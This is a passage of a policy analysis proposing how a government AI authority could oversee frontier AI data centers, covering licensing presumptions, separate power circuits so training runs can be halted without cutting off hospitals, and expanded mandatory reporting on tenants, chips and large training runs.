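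The authority could also reduce the number of cases it has to decide. The FCC now presumes that a cable applicant can skip Team Telecom review if it meets ten security standards, Greenberg Traurig reports. The draft rule backed this presumption with annual reports, outside audits and the threat of losing the license. An AI authority could similarly presume that landlords can skip review if they have good security and tenants it has recently reviewed. It should be more cautious about doing so for a developer's new models, since a good record with a weaker model is less reliable evidence about a stronger one.

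### Hospitals and banks on the same campus

Suppose the developer refuses to stop a dangerous training run, and the landlord won't cut it off. If the utility can disconnect only the whole campus, it would also shut off the 300 MW that serves hospitals and banks. Few judges would order that, and the developer would know it. A company might even mix its training with essential services to deter a shutdown.

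The authority can deal with this before the campus opens by requiring the frontier halls to have their own circuits, cooling and backup power. Engineers can plan for that fairly easily in a new campus, but in an old one they might have to rewire halls that are in use. The authority might then have to settle for cutting a hall's network links.

Separate circuits don't help a hospital that uses the developer's own models, because those may run in the same halls as the training. A suspension should specify which work must stop. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it left its older models running. An order against a training run could similarly leave every released model available. If a released model is the danger, the authority would have to weigh the harm to patients and bank customers from losing it against the harm the model might do. The authority should ask essential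 customers in advance which backup systems they have.

### Reporting without a certificate

A lighter version would only require infrastructure agencies to share information. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act (H.R. 9183), a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán, could be adapted for this. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) explains that the bill covers any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses AI computing and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW. The operator would report its environmental impacts to EPA every year, and the public could read everything except confidential business information.

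A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary. Under the new one, EPA could fine an operator whose report was more than six months late, though the bill doesn't set the amount or give EPA extra money. Senator Ed Markey has introduced a Senate version. Like the licensing bills, the bill will have to start again in January, but Barragán sits on one of the House committees that would consider it.

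An environmental report can tell an AI authority where the big sites are. The authority would need several more fields to know which ones to inspect:

| Added field | What the authority would learn |
|---|---|
| Owner, operator and every large tenant | Which developers use the site, and how much capacity each has across all its sites |
| Number and type of chips | How much computing the site can do, which varies several-fold for the same electricity |
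| Share of computing used for training, research and customers | Whether the site matters for frontier development |
| Largest training run in the past year, and any larger one planned | Whether the developer has duties under a compute threshold |
| Power generated on site | Whether the utility's figures leave out part of the load |
| Security standard and date of the last outside audit | Which sites may be easy targets for thieves |

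Some reports would also need to come earlier. A 1,000 MW campus can perform 10^26 operations in about four days, so an annual report could arrive almost a year after the run it describes. Operators should report new frontier tenants and large runs before they start, and include everything else in the annual report.

The 50 MW threshold is also slightly too high, because it misses the 46 MW site. S. 4213, another bill before Congress, has a 25 MW threshold, but its energy and water reports go to the states, so someone would have to combine them.

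EPA wouldn't need to understand the new fields, because operators could put them in a confidential annex that EPA passes on unread. Companies would object to publishing their tenants and chip counts, with some justification, since a public list of the sites that hold the most valuable models would help thieves. CAISI could receive the annex before Congress creates any licensing authority, and compare it with what developers say in their voluntary testing agreements.
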